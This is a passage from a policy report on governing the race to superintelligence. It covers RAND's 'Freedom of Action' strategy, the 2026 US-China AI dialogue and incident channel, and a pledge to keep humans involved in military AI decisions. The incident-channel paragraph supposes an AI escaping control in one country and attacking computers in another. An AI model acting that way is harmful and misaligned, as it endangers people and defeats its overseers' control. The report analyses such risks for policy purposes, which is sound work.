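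Rendall and colleagues have more hope for joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if talks on limits failed. This research would help whichever country got ASI first keep control of it. The two sides would have to choose the topics carefully, because some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable.

RAND recommends a strategy it calls Freedom of Action (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND thinks the United States can't yet know which approach is best because five questions are unresolved: how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad. It therefore recommends spending money now on AI safety, ways to monitor compute and check compliance with agreements, modernising the security services,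 and emergency plans.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes the idea and compares current American policy to putting all one's money into a car's engine and none into its brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends preparing for a dangerous transition without trying to win the race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of sabotage.

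The problem with keeping options open is that some options expire. Export controls have to limit a rival's chips before an intelligence explosion starts, and a leader can't slow down safely once it has lost its lead. A government following RAND's advice would therefore need to decide in advance what evidence would make it commit to one option. Keeping options open is still the best starting point of the five, because better security, biological defences and ways to check agreements would be useful whether ASI had one holder or many. Racing, by contrast, is a good policy only if several doubtful assumptions are all true.

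### What the United States and China agreed

The US and China agreed on a way to talk about AI before they agreed on any limits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the agreement isn't specifically about ASI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports the dialogue and the channel but gives no details.

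The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He later described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This rule would allow AI to carry out smaller attacks by itself, perhaps including the quiet sabotage that seems most likely between rivals with ASI.

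Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of November 28, neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Checking compliance would be difficult. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve an AI's plan is involved but hardly in charge, and a foreign inspector couldn't easily tell the difference. Each side would also be tempted to give its officers less time if it thought the other was doing so.

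The incident channel may be more useful. If an AI escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other, a quick warning could prevent a war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. To use the channel, a government would also have to admit that it had lost control of a system, perhaps one it had kept secret.

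So far, the two governments have agreed to make the race to ASI a little less dangerous, but not to limit who can build it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the pledge, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

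### Testing a preference for one outcome

Anyone who prefers one holder of ASI or several should say how many holders they have in mind, which weapons those holders could make, how well others could defend against them, and who would control each system. They should then estimate the risk over at least fifty years, because sole possession may carry most of its risk at the start, while a balance of power carries some every year. Anyone assessing a policy should ask what would happen if ASI spread a year sooner or ten years later than the policy's supporters expect. It is a mistake to treat two holders and two million as the same case, or to assume that one's own country would be a kind sole ruler and every other country a cruel one.
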